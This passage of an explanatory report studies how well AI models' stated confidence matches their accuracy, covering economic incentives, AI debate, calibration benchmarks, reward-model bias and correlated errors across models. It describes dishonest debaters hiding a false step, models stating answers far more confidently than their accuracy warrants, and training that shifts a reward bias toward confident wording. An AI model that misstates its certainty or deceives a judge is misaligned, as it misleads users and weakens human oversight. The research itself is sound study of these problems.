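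If the models sound equally sure every time, the user knows only that answers are right 75% of the time on average, and always acts. If the models disclose how likely each answer is to be right, the user acts on the 90% answers and checks the rest. The average payoffs below are for the user, a provider that earns an extra 0.2 whenever the user acts, and a cautious provider that loses 0.1 whenever the user acts, perhaps because it fears lawsuits.

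| | Models always sound sure | Models disclose the difference |
|---|---|---|
| User | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Provider with a 0.2 bonus | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Cautious provider | 0.65 | 0.75 |

If every provider has the 0.2 bonus, none gains by disclosing, however many providers there are. Any weighted average of their aims contains the same bonus, because the weights can't be negative and so can't cancel it. The best choice of c reduces the mismatch to 0.1, so the theorem guarantees only that the user will come within 0.2 of the ideal. Disclosure by every provider is also an equilibrium, since no provider can hide what the others reveal, but they would all prefer the equilibrium in which none discloses.

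A single cautious provider changes this, because it gains by disclosing the difference and the others can't undo the disclosure. In the table, one third of the bonus provider's payoff plus two thirds of the cautious provider's equals the user's payoff in both columns, so the condition holds exactly. A provider doesn't have to be cautious to gain by disclosing, though. With these numbers, any bonus below 0.1 is small enough. Competition fails when every provider has a large bias in the same direction.

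The example leaves out that companies earn money when users choose their product. If users choose the product that leads them to the best decisions, companies have more reason to disclose information, like the advisers in Au and Kawai's model. If users choose the product that sounds most certain, that income adds to the bonus.

### Audiences who want agreement

Economists who study the news have modelled customers who want something besides accuracy. Mullainathan and Shleifer (2004), in *The Market for News*, assume that newspapers receive some data, d, and can slant the report. Readers dislike slanted reports, but they also dislike reports that conflict with what they already believe, b. When all readers share the same belief, a newspaper without competitors does best by reporting

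n = [φ/(χ + φ)]b + [χ/(χ + φ)]d,

where φ measures how much readers dislike being contradicted and χ how much they dislike slant. If the two are equal, readers expect growth of 3% and the data show 1%, the paper reports an impression of 2%.

In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, adding a second newspaper lowers the price but doesn't remove the slant, because both papers want the same readers. When readers' beliefs differ, each paper slants more heavily towards its own audience. Someone who reads both can then get an unbiased picture, but very few people read both. If readers want only accuracy, even a monopolist reports the data without slant. Mullainathan and Shleifer conclude that variety among readers matters more for accuracy than competition itself.

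A widespread preference for definite answers would have the same effect as a belief that all readers share. A chatbot that admitted doubt would survive only if enough customers wanted that. Whether users reward confidence in this way has to be tested empirically.

Even customers who want only the truth can push advisers towards telling them what they expect. Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro showed this in a 2006 paper on media bias and reputation. A reader might be 80% sure of a claim and think a news outlet is equally likely to be excellent (always right) or useless (right half the time). The reader's belief that the outlet is excellent rises from 50% to 62% if the outlet confirms the claim, and falls to 29% if it denies the claim. An outlet that cares about its reputation therefore has a reason to confirm the claim even when its own reporters have found it false.

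The incentive changes if the reader later learns the truth. A correct report then raises the reader's belief that the outlet is excellent to 67%, whatever the reader first thought, and a wrong one lowers it to zero. Gentzkow and Shapiro accordingly found less bias where readers get independent evidence of what happened. Competition can help because a rival outlet's report can provide that evidence, but the rival has to make different errors, unlike the three chatbots that all named Francis as pope after his death.

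Later feedback doesn't guarantee honesty either. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) analyses experts who want to appear well informed and whose audience eventually sees the outcome. Such experts typically don't want to report exactly what they know, and in equilibrium they can credibly communicate only part of it. A proper scoring rule is designed to make honesty the best policy, but an audience judging an expert may not reward an honest "60%" in the same way.

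### The case for debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate between AI systems as a way for people to judge answers they couldn't work out themselves. The hope, as Collina and colleagues put it, is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Companies in a market can share a bias, but the two sides in a debate have opposite aims because a human judge picks only one winner. They therefore can't both gain by hiding the same fact.

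Suppose one debater claims a false total for 1,024 receipts, and the other objects. The first must then state a subtotal for each half. Since the two subtotals have to add up to the false total, at least one of them is false. The objector points to that half, and the first debater has to split it again. After ten rounds a single receipt remains, so a judge with no time to add up 1,024 numbers can settle the dispute by checking ten small sums and that receipt.

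Irving and his co-authors described this advantage using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge who can do only fast computations can settle questions that have a short, checkable proof if one adviser helps. If the same judge watches a debate between perfect players, the judge can settle a much larger class of questions, including who can force a win in many board games. The result depends on perfect play, so experiments are needed to find out whether real debaters and judges come close.

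The receipts also make the objector's job unusually easy, because anyone who can add can find the false half. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a harder case in 2020. A dishonest debater makes an argument with many plausible steps, at least one of them false. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to find the faulty step. The judge then sees a detailed case and an opponent who can't say what is wrong with it. The judge can't simply reject long arguments, because some true conclusions have no short argument to support them.

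In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a remedy in which the opponent assigns probabilities to the steps instead of having to name the false one. Their guarantee covers only arguments whose conclusions don't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities.

In its basic form, debate also works only if one of the two answers is right. Grok and Gemini were both wrong about the Glasgow fire, so a judge choosing between their answers would have picked a wrong one either way. Because each debater is rewarded only for winning, neither has a reason to admit doubts about its own case. The judge has to work out how uncertain the winning answer is from the opponent's attacks.

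## Whether models' stated confidence matches their accuracy

If each model in a debate could state accurately how likely it was to be right, the judge wouldn't have to infer uncertainty from one side's attacks on the other. To state this accurately, a model needs some internal sign of which answers are likely to be wrong, and its reply has to reflect it. Researchers can look for this sign in several ways, but few of those methods are available to chatbot users.

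### Four ways to measure confidence

A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens and gives every possible next token a probability. Researchers can combine the probabilities of the tokens in an answer into a single figure, often using the geometric mean, which doesn't penalise an answer for being long. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the figure is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. This figure depends on the exact wording, so it can be low when the model gives a fact a high probability but splits that probability among many phrasings. In a variant, researchers ask the model whether its answer is true and use the probability it gives to the word "true".

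Another approach is to ask the same question many times, with some randomness in the output, and group the answers that mean the same thing. Suppose seven answers out of ten name one city, two name another and one names a third. Confidence in the first city is then 70%. A related measure, semantic entropy, uses the sizes of all the groups:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. It is 0 when every answer agrees and about 0.80 in this example. Phrasing no longer matters, but each question requires ten answers instead of one, and an error that the model repeats every time looks like knowledge.

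Researchers can also ask the model for a percentage, or judge how sure its words sound.

| Signal | What it measures | Whether a user can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | How strongly the model favoured the words it produced | Rarely, because most commercial services withhold them |
| Agreement among repeated answers | How consistently the model gives the same answer | Only by asking many times and comparing |
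| Stated percentage | The chance of being right that the model reports | Yes, if the user asks for it |
| Hedging words | How sure the reply sounds | Yes, in every reply |

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) compares these signals on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions OpenAI used in its own comparison. It scores wording with a small program trained on people's ratings of hedged sentences. Each cell below gives the calibration error in percentage points, then the AUROC.

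| Model | Ordinary wording | Wording when told to hedge if unsure | Stated percentage | Agreement among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47 / 0.50 | 47 / 0.53 | 43 / 0.72 | Not tested |
| GPT-5-mini | 48 / 0.76 | 34 / 0.81 | 29 / 0.81 | 26 / 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54 / 0.62 | 20 / 0.82 | 49 / 0.49 | Not tested |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73 / 0.50 | 54 / 0.66 | 69 / 0.71 | 22 / 0.82 |

In these results, percentages were not consistently more reliable than words. GPT-5's ordinary wording was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones (AUROC 0.50). Its percentages were far too high, but they separated right from wrong moderately well, so the model had usable information that its prose left out. Claude Sonnet 4's percentages were no better than chance, but its hedges, when researchers asked for them, were among the best signals in the table.

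The AUROC figures count a refusal as zero confidence, but the calibration errors exclude refusals. This probably helps GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer most SimpleQA questions when Kalai and colleagues tested it, and may explain why it did better than the larger GPT-5. Tao and colleagues found that GPT-5's percentages and hedges became more reliable when it could reason for about 1,000 tokens before answering.

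Calibration depends heavily on how hard the questions are. GPT-5-mini got about 20% of SimpleQA right and nearly 60% of NQ-Open, an easier set of factual questions. The calibration error of its ordinary wording was 48 points on SimpleQA and 25 on NQ-Open. A model that sounds equally sure of everything will look better calibrated on easier questions because it gets more of them right.

### Stated percentages on very hard questions

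Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions in mathematics, the sciences, the humanities and other subjects, written by specialists so that a quick web search won't answer them. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that leading models had low accuracy and poor calibration on the exam. Scale Labs, which publishes a leaderboard for the exam, calculates calibration error from the confidence each model states. It squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, averages them and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more.

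The Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces Scale AI's results for 1 May 2026, and an earlier version of the article gives those for 18 February. The last column below is 100 minus each model's accuracy, which is roughly the calibration error the model would have if it stated 100% confidence in every answer.

| Model | Date of results | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% sure |
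|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | February 2026 | 32% | 49 | 68 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | May 2026 | 44% | 38 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | May 2026 | 46% | 51 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May 2026 | 36% | 47 | 64 |
| Kimi K2.5 | May 2026 | 24% | 67 | 76 |
| Nova Pro | May 2026 | 4% | 80 | 96 |

The more accurate models have lower calibration errors, but much of the difference comes from their getting more questions right. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy in the table, yet its calibration error was only about 3 points lower than if it had claimed certainty every time. GPT-5.4 Pro's calibration error was 11 points lower than GPT-5 Pro's, but its accuracy was nearly 13 points higher. A model that always claimed certainty would have reduced its calibration error by nearly 13 points with the same gain in accuracy, so GPT-5.4 Pro made no progress by that comparison.

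The research organisation FutureHouse suggested in July 2025 that the exam's own answers to around 30% of its text-only chemistry and biology questions were wrong, and the exam's team partly replicated the finding. A faulty answer key makes a confident, correct model look overconfident. This could explain some of the errors in the table, but hardly gaps of 40 to 80 points across the whole exam.

### Tests that subtract points for wrong answers

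Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test that gives models a reason to decline. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and their 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models answer without web access. The instructions tell them to answer only if confident, because declining is better than being wrong. A right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses one point, and a refusal or a partly right answer scores zero. The net score is

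100 × (right − wrong) / all questions.

Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did *not* get right. GPT-5's rate was 81% in November 2025, but it answered 49% of all the questions wrong, because it got 39% right and the rate applies only to the remaining 61%.

To make the results easier to compare, the table below includes missing shares calculated from the published ones. The November 2025 figures come from Jackson and colleagues. The figures for the two Gemini 3 models and GPT-5.5 come from later results pages by Artificial Analysis, and the October figures come from its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. That revision removed questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

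| Model | Date | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | November 2025 | 16% | 22% | 62% | −6 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 5 |
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Early 2026 | 56% | 40% | 4% | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Early 2026 | 55% | 22% | 23% | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 |
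| Claude Fable 5.1 | October 2026 (revised test) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 (revised test) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |

Models have improved quickly on this test. The best net score was 4.8 in November 2025, and by September 2026 Artificial Analysis scored GPT-6 Astra at 44 on the original version. But answering more questions correctly and declining at the right time are still separate abilities. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered no more questions correctly than Gemini 3 Pro, but it gave just over half as many wrong answers. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy when it came out, according to Artificial Analysis, but it was wrong on more than a third of the questions.

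In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon. But among answers that were either right or wrong, Carbon's were right about 93% of the time, against 76% for Fable. A user who can easily check answers might prefer Fable, while one who can't would be safer with Carbon.

General ability was a poor predictor of net score when the test began. Jackson and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok 4 Fast, which both scored higher on Artificial Analysis's index of overall capability. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead at the time to its low hallucination rates, and the positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to accuracy. But a low hallucination rate isn't worth much alone. In September 2026, the very small model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, because it declined nearly every question it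 couldn't answer correctly.

AA-Omniscience tests when models answer rather than decline, which isn't quite the same as calibration. Two models with identical internal confidence could score differently if one answered more readily. Ordinary users also don't usually tell a chatbot that declining is better than being wrong.

### Whether hedges follow internal uncertainty

Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, tested whether models hedge more when they are less sure. They used 16 models and ten sets of questions. For each reply, they took these steps:

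1. A judge model splits the reply into separate claims and scores how decisively the reply states each one, from 0 to 1.
2. The original model answers the same question 20 more times.
3. The judge checks how many of those answers support each claim, which gives the model's internal confidence in it.
4. The faithfulness of the reply is 1 minus the average gap between decisiveness and internal confidence.

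For example, a model might reply that a bridge opened in 1932, probably in March. All 20 further answers support the year, so its internal confidence is 1, and the reply states it with a decisiveness of 1. Eight of the 20 support the month, so its internal confidence is 0.4, but "probably" has a decisiveness of 0.7. The gaps are 0 and 0.3, which average 0.15, so the reply's faithfulness is 0.85.

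Liu and colleagues then averaged faithfulness over ten levels of internal confidence, weighting each level equally so that questions that were easy for the model wouldn't dominate. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5 on this measure. Without special instructions, the 16 models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54, and they often gave emphatic answers that they contradicted when asked the same question again. Adding a simple instruction to express uncertainty raised the averages only to between 0.50 and 0.62, even when the researchers picked the best of four versions for each model and question set.

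Improving a model's confidence estimates doesn't necessarily improve its wording. One established method asks the model to set out relevant facts and reflect on them before it estimates its confidence. When Liu and colleagues combined this method with an instruction to hedge, GPT-4o-mini's faithfulness on one set of factual questions fell from 0.57 to 0.21.

MetaFaith's own remedy, which has the same name, uses a language model to write instructions for the answering model. The instructions describe the answering model as highly aware of its own uncertainty and give examples of hedging phrases. On the same questions, GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 0.57 to 0.75 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 0.60 to about 0.73. Accuracy changed little. In a separate comparison, people preferred the resulting answers 83% of the time over those produced with the simple instruction.

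These gains are hard to interpret, because a score of 0.75 on this measure doesn't by itself show that a model hedges the claims it is less confident in. A model that stated every claim with a decisiveness of 0.5 would get the same score, since its average distance from the ten confidence levels would be 0.25. The correlation between decisiveness and internal confidence is more informative, and with the simpler instructions it was only 0.19 for Gemini and 0.23 for GPT-4o-mini. Both models are several generations behind current ones.

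### What "very likely" is worth

Researchers have to turn hedges into numbers before they can compare them with accuracy rates. Tao and colleagues collected 10,000 hedged sentences and had five people rate each one from 0 to 100. After they discarded ratings that looked careless or fell far from the average, only 1,622 sentences still had three or more ratings. Even careful readers can disagree, and Tao and colleagues accept that either 30% or 70% would be a reasonable reading of "I believe the answer is apple".

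In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) treat the meaning of a hedged sentence as a spread of readings. They describe it with a Beta distribution, a curve over values from 0 to 1. Its mean is the average reading, and a second quantity measures how closely readers agree. Two phrases could both average 70%, one because every reader takes it to mean 70% and the other because half take it to mean 50% and half 90%. The second phrase would mislead some readers even if 70% of the answers containing it were right.

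Models also use hedges differently from how people read them. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled the values people assigned to 115 phrases in earlier psychology studies, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. They then gave models a list of such phrases to use in their answers and calculated which values would best predict whether the answers were right. The results below are for GPT-4o on SciQ, a set of science questions.

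| Phrase | Value to people | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 92% | 100% |
| Almost certain | 92% | 68% |
| Very likely | 85% | 36% |
| Likely | 66% | 0% |
| I think | 63% | 71% |

A reader who took GPT-4o's "very likely" literally would be far too trusting, and would also be wrong to rank it above "I think". But the fitted values reflect how the phrases were associated with right and wrong answers in one data set. They don't measure the model's understanding of the phrases, and they aren't accuracy rates. The 0% for "likely" doesn't mean that every answer containing the word was wrong, because the method averages the values of all the phrases in an answer and pulls the values of similar phrases towards each other. It appears to judge similarity by shared letters, so "likely" may have been drawn towards "unlikely". "Can", "reasonable to assume" and "very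 likely" all have the same value, which also suggests the figures are coarse.

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GPT-4o's hedges predicted whether its answers were right with an AUROC of 0.41 when scored with the human values. Its wrong answers therefore tended to sound slightly surer than its right ones. The fitted values raised the AUROC to about 0.6. Values fitted to one model worked fairly well for others on SciQ, with AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.72. A company could use such a conversion internally, but users reading the words would still apply their own values.

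### How far instructions and training repair the wording

Tao and colleagues found that the effect of telling a model to hedge varies widely between models. The instruction cut the calibration error of Claude Sonnet 4's wording from 54 points to 20 but left GPT-5's at 47. Users rarely think to give such an instruction, so the researchers tried training a small model, Qwen3-8B, to hedge by default.

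Researchers asked Qwen3-8B each of 200 SimpleQA questions ten times and used the agreement among its answers to assign one of five confidence levels. Larger models then wrote sentences that gave the answers at the assigned levels, and the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 8,000 of these sentences. On NQ-Open, the calibration error of its wording fell from 44 points to 28, and its AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.73. On other SimpleQA questions, which were much harder for it, the calibration error fell only from 78 points to 76, and the AUROC rose from 0.48 to 0.58. The training taught the model to express uncertainty that already showed in the disagreement among its answers, so it couldn't do much about errors the model made consistently.

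Yeh and colleagues edited models' replies without changing the models themselves. Their system estimates how confident a reply sounds and corrects that estimate using a record of which past answers were right. It then finds phrases that express the corrected confidence and has another model rewrite the reply with them. Across five open models, this reduced calibration error by up to 58% on the kinds of question used to make the correction. Language models, not people, judged how confident the phrases sounded, so it is unclear how well the rewritten answers would work for human readers.

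### Reward models and confident wording

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second model that scores answers to approximate human preferences. If the reward model gives confident answers higher scores, training will encourage the chatbot to sound confident whether or not its answers are right.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found indirect evidence of this while studying a different fault. Reward models tend to favour long answers, so the researchers trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with a penalty for length:

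adjusted reward = original reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100).

They ran the training four times each with λ equal to 0, 4 and 8. Training without a penalty left the model's stated confidence and accuracy unchanged. With a penalty, its answers became shorter, as intended, but its confidence rose and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions hardly changed, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice scores would have thought the correction had worked.

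Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the length penalty led training to favour confident answers instead of long ones. That is consistent with a reward model that somewhat prefers confident answers, but it doesn't prove that preference, because shorter answers also leave less room for reasoning, and reasoning helped calibration in GPT-5. The runs without a penalty count against the claim that training on a reward model always makes a model overconfident. Liu and colleagues' results for Tulu 3, a family of open models, also give that claim little support. Without an instruction to hedge, the 8-billion-parameter version had an average faithfulness of 0.40 both before and after training on human-style preferences.

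Directly correcting a reward model's bias toward confidence could lead training to exploit its bias toward length or flattery instead. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published attempts to correct reward-model biases and found none with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than shifted it to another feature. They recommend training or selecting answers with the corrected reward model, then measuring the answers' length, confidence, flattery and correctness together. Damani and colleagues subtracted the Brier loss from the reward, which avoids guessing how people will rate a hedged answer but works only for questions with an answer key.

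Models can thus partly detect when they are likely to be wrong, but they disclose it less reliably. GPT-5's stated percentages had an AUROC of 0.72 on questions where its ordinary wording had 0.50, which is no better than chance. The better results for Claude Sonnet 4's hedges suggest that developers could close much of that gap. How well models can detect their own errors would then limit what they can disclose. The best AUROC on SimpleQA in Tao and colleagues' comparison was 0.84, for the percentages stated by the small GPT-5-nano. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, even a model with an AUROC of 0.85 had to withhold more than a quarter of its correct answers to bring its error rate down to 5%.

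## Whether different models make different mistakes

A second model can expose errors that the first can't detect in its own answers, but only if it doesn't make the same ones.

### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose a user asks n models to estimate a quantity, such as a city's population, and averages their answers. If each model's error has variance σ² and any two models' errors have correlation r, the error of the average has variance

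σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

With independent errors it would be σ²/n. The n models are therefore worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. As n grows, this approaches 1/r, so adding more models soon stops helping.

Voting has a similar limit. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) analyses majority votes between two possible answers, where each model is right with probability a and the models' underlying tendencies to err have correlation ρ. Even with unlimited voters, the vote is wrong with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a)/√ρ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The last column below gives this probability for models that are each wrong 20% of the time.

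| Correlation | Three models are worth | Unlimited models are worth | Errors left after an unlimited vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | No limit | 0% |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 5 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 17% |

The correlation for votes is usually higher than the plain correlation between models' right-or-wrong marks. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports correlations of 0.78 for the underlying tendency and 0.53 for the marks on one set of maths problems.

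The 0.77 in the table comes from a forecasting study, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026). It asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 already resolved questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. Each error was the stated probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The errors of the three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.771, so together the models were worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. The correlation was 0.78 after removing 154 questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

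Part of the correlation between the models' errors comes from the scoring, because all the errors on a question are measured against the same outcome. If three forecasters picked random probabilities near 50%, their forecasts would all be too low whenever an event happened and too high whenever it didn't, so their errors would be highly correlated even though they shared no mistaken belief. The three models did share one bias, overestimating the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. These models were also far from the newest available when the paper appeared.

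Averaging different models' answers doesn't remove a bias that all the models share. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. Repeated estimates from one model scattered independently around that model's average, but different models' averages tended to miss in the same direction. The correlation between models' errors was 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures less affected by extreme quantities. In one comparison, averaging across the models didn't reduce the bias at all, though it would have cut the bias to about a quarter of its size if the models' errors had been independent.

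### How often models share wrong answers

Two accurate models will agree on most questions because both are right. To separate shared errors from shared knowledge, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses data from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected from random choice |
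|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions they both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

More accurate models had more similar errors, even after controlling for shared developers. On Helm, the researchers' regression implies about 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy and 74% for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate. Having the same developer added only about 2 percentage points, so choosing chatbots from different companies gives limited protection. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models were more similar.

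This may mean that models are converging, but it could also reflect which questions accurate models still get wrong. These are mostly hard questions, which may have unusually tempting wrong options or faulty answer keys. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong options alike.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models on ten benchmarks to see how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate and adjust for the overlap expected from wrong answers that models in general tend to give. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete overlap, shared failure averaged 0.17 for the pairs with the most similar writing patterns and 0.09 for the least similar. These figures are modest, but the adjustment discounts widely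 shared wrong answers, which are the ones most likely to mislead a user who compares several chatbots.

If every model answers a question wrongly, no way of choosing among their answers can produce the right one. Suppose 5% of questions fool every model, and each model independently misses 20% of the rest. Two models will both be wrong on 8.8% of questions, while ten or a thousand will all be wrong on about 5%. Chen found that 67 models from 21 providers all missed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%.

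Many of those 17 may be grading errors. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) reports that Qwen3-235B alone solved all but 7 of the same benchmark's 500 problems at least once in twelve attempts. Chen's comparison of question formats is more informative. For each of 79 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model chose the right option. When Chen removed the options, all the models failed on the same 10 questions. When dozens of models choose among a few options, at least one will often guess correctly, so multiple-choice tests can understate how often all models fail on the open questions that people ask chatbots.

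### When voting helps

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models without web access on 305 questions with four options each. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

| Way of answering | Share right |
|---|---|
| Average of the 15 models | 74.6% |
| Majority vote of all 15 | 84.3% |
| Best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% |
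| At least one model right | 98.4% |

If 15 models of this average accuracy made independent errors, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time, so shared errors lowered the vote's accuracy by roughly 14 points. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models and was almost 10 points better than the average one. Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting doesn't help is therefore true only for someone who already knows which model is best. The vote also gave Command R, which got 57.7% right, as much weight as Gemini.

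Other tests also found that weak or similar voters can outvote a strong model. Chen tested all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models. On average, the vote scored 10 points below the group's best member on a hard question set and 2 points below on an easier mix. Rosales and Miret (2025) found in *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?* that votes among different models usually scored between the best and worst members. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), 17 models answered questions about images. A weighted vote got 86.7% right, and the best model got 86.3%. On 2.5% of the questions, the best model was usually right but the vote was always wrong, partly because five of the 17 models came from one family and tended to make the same errors.

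Mixed groups do better when their members are about equally good. Chen compared three models of similar accuracy with three answers from the best single model. The correlation between errors was 0.80 for the single model's answers and 0.42 for the different models' answers. The mixed group scored 2.7 points higher on average. On maths problems, where the different models' errors were more correlated, the advantage was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance.

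Liu reports larger gains. Qwen3-235B produced twelve solutions to each problem, and Liu compared taking the most common answer with taking the answer favoured by a panel of four models from different companies.

| Questions | Most common answer from Qwen | Panel's choice |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition maths (30) | 36.7% | 56.7% |
| OlympiadBench, olympiad problems (674) | 65.4% | 72.6% |
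| GPQA, graduate science (198) | 33.3% | 35.9% |

The 20-point gain on AIME amounts to six questions, and the difference on GPQA could be chance. The OlympiadBench result is more reliable. The mixed panel may have done better because its other models were better than Qwen, but Liu also reports an advantage for mixed panels when the models' accuracy was matched. A wrong answer in maths can be almost any number, so models that make unrelated errors rarely give the same one.

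### Disagreement as a sign of error

Disagreement among models can alert a user to a possible error even when no vote can find the right answer. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this catches errors that a model makes consistently. It compared ten answers from one model with ten from five models, two from each. The five small models came from different companies, and the tasks included trivia, translation and maths.

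Disagreement among the five models separated right answers from wrong ones better than disagreement among one model's own answers. It was most useful when the model being checked kept giving the same answer. It also worked best on tasks with a single correct answer.

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) tested a simpler check, in which a second model answers the same question and a different answer counts as a warning. The paper compared this check with the semantic entropy of ten answers from the original model. The figures are AUROCs, averaged over pairs of small models.

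| Questions | A second model answers differently | Ten answers from one model vary |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Trivia with a source text | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Trivia without a source text | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| School maths | 0.90 | 0.73 |

The second model was more than 5 percentage points more accurate than the first in every pair, so some of the benefit came from consulting a better model. How the researchers used it also mattered. When they asked it whether the first model's answer was right, the AUROC was only 0.51 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. A user with two chatbots may therefore learn more by asking both the original question than by asking one to check the other's answer.

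Gorbett and Jana also measured how improbable the wording of one model's answer was under a second model. On MMLU, this measure had an average AUROC of 0.73, against 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. But on trivia questions, with one pair of models that were almost equally accurate, it scored 0.42, worse than chance, while the first model's own uncertainty scored 0.85. The method fails when both models lack the same knowledge.

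Agreement among models is much stronger evidence on some tests than on others. On the Colombian law questions, all 15 models were right on 95 and all were wrong on 5, so a unanimous answer was right at least 95% of the time. Liu's panel of four models gave the same wrong answer to none of the AIME problems, but to 14.3% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test with up to ten options. Since the panel got only 45.8% of that test right, at least 24% of its unanimous answers were wrong. That figure may be unreliable. One panel member, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 85% on a sample of the same test in Chen's study, so Liu's set-up may have lowered the models' scores or misread their answers.

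*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which tested models on software tasks, treats agreement between models as weak evidence of correctness and disagreement as strong evidence that something needs checking. The researchers found the first faulty code translation that had gone undetected because a second model had produced something different. Two different outputs can both be acceptable in software, but when a question has only one right answer, at least one of two conflicting answers must be wrong. Models that give the same answer may still both be wrong.

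Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of questions, and if each picks at random among the three wrong options, they give the same wrong answer on a third of those. If their errors instead have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on 12% of questions, and if they match as often as models do on Helm, they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those.

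| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an answer is right when the models agree | 98% | 91% |
| Chance that the first model is right when they disagree | 46% | 38% |
| Share of the first model's errors that disagreement reveals | 93% | 64% |

Disagreement is a strong warning in both cases, because it lowers the chance that the first model is right from 80% to less than half. When errors are shared, agreement still raises that chance, but a user who treats it as proof will miss more than a third of the first model's errors.

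After a warning, the user still has to find the right answer, and another model may not help. Chen gave GPT-5-mini a summary of each model's strengths and asked it to choose the best model for each question. GPT-5-mini always chose the model with the highest overall score, so it missed the right answer whenever that model was wrong and another was right.

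## How people respond when an AI states its uncertainty

Most people who ask a chatbot a question see one answer, with no other model's answer to compare it with and often no statement of uncertainty. They still form an impression of the system's confidence, which affects whether they accept the answer, check it or admit that they don't know.

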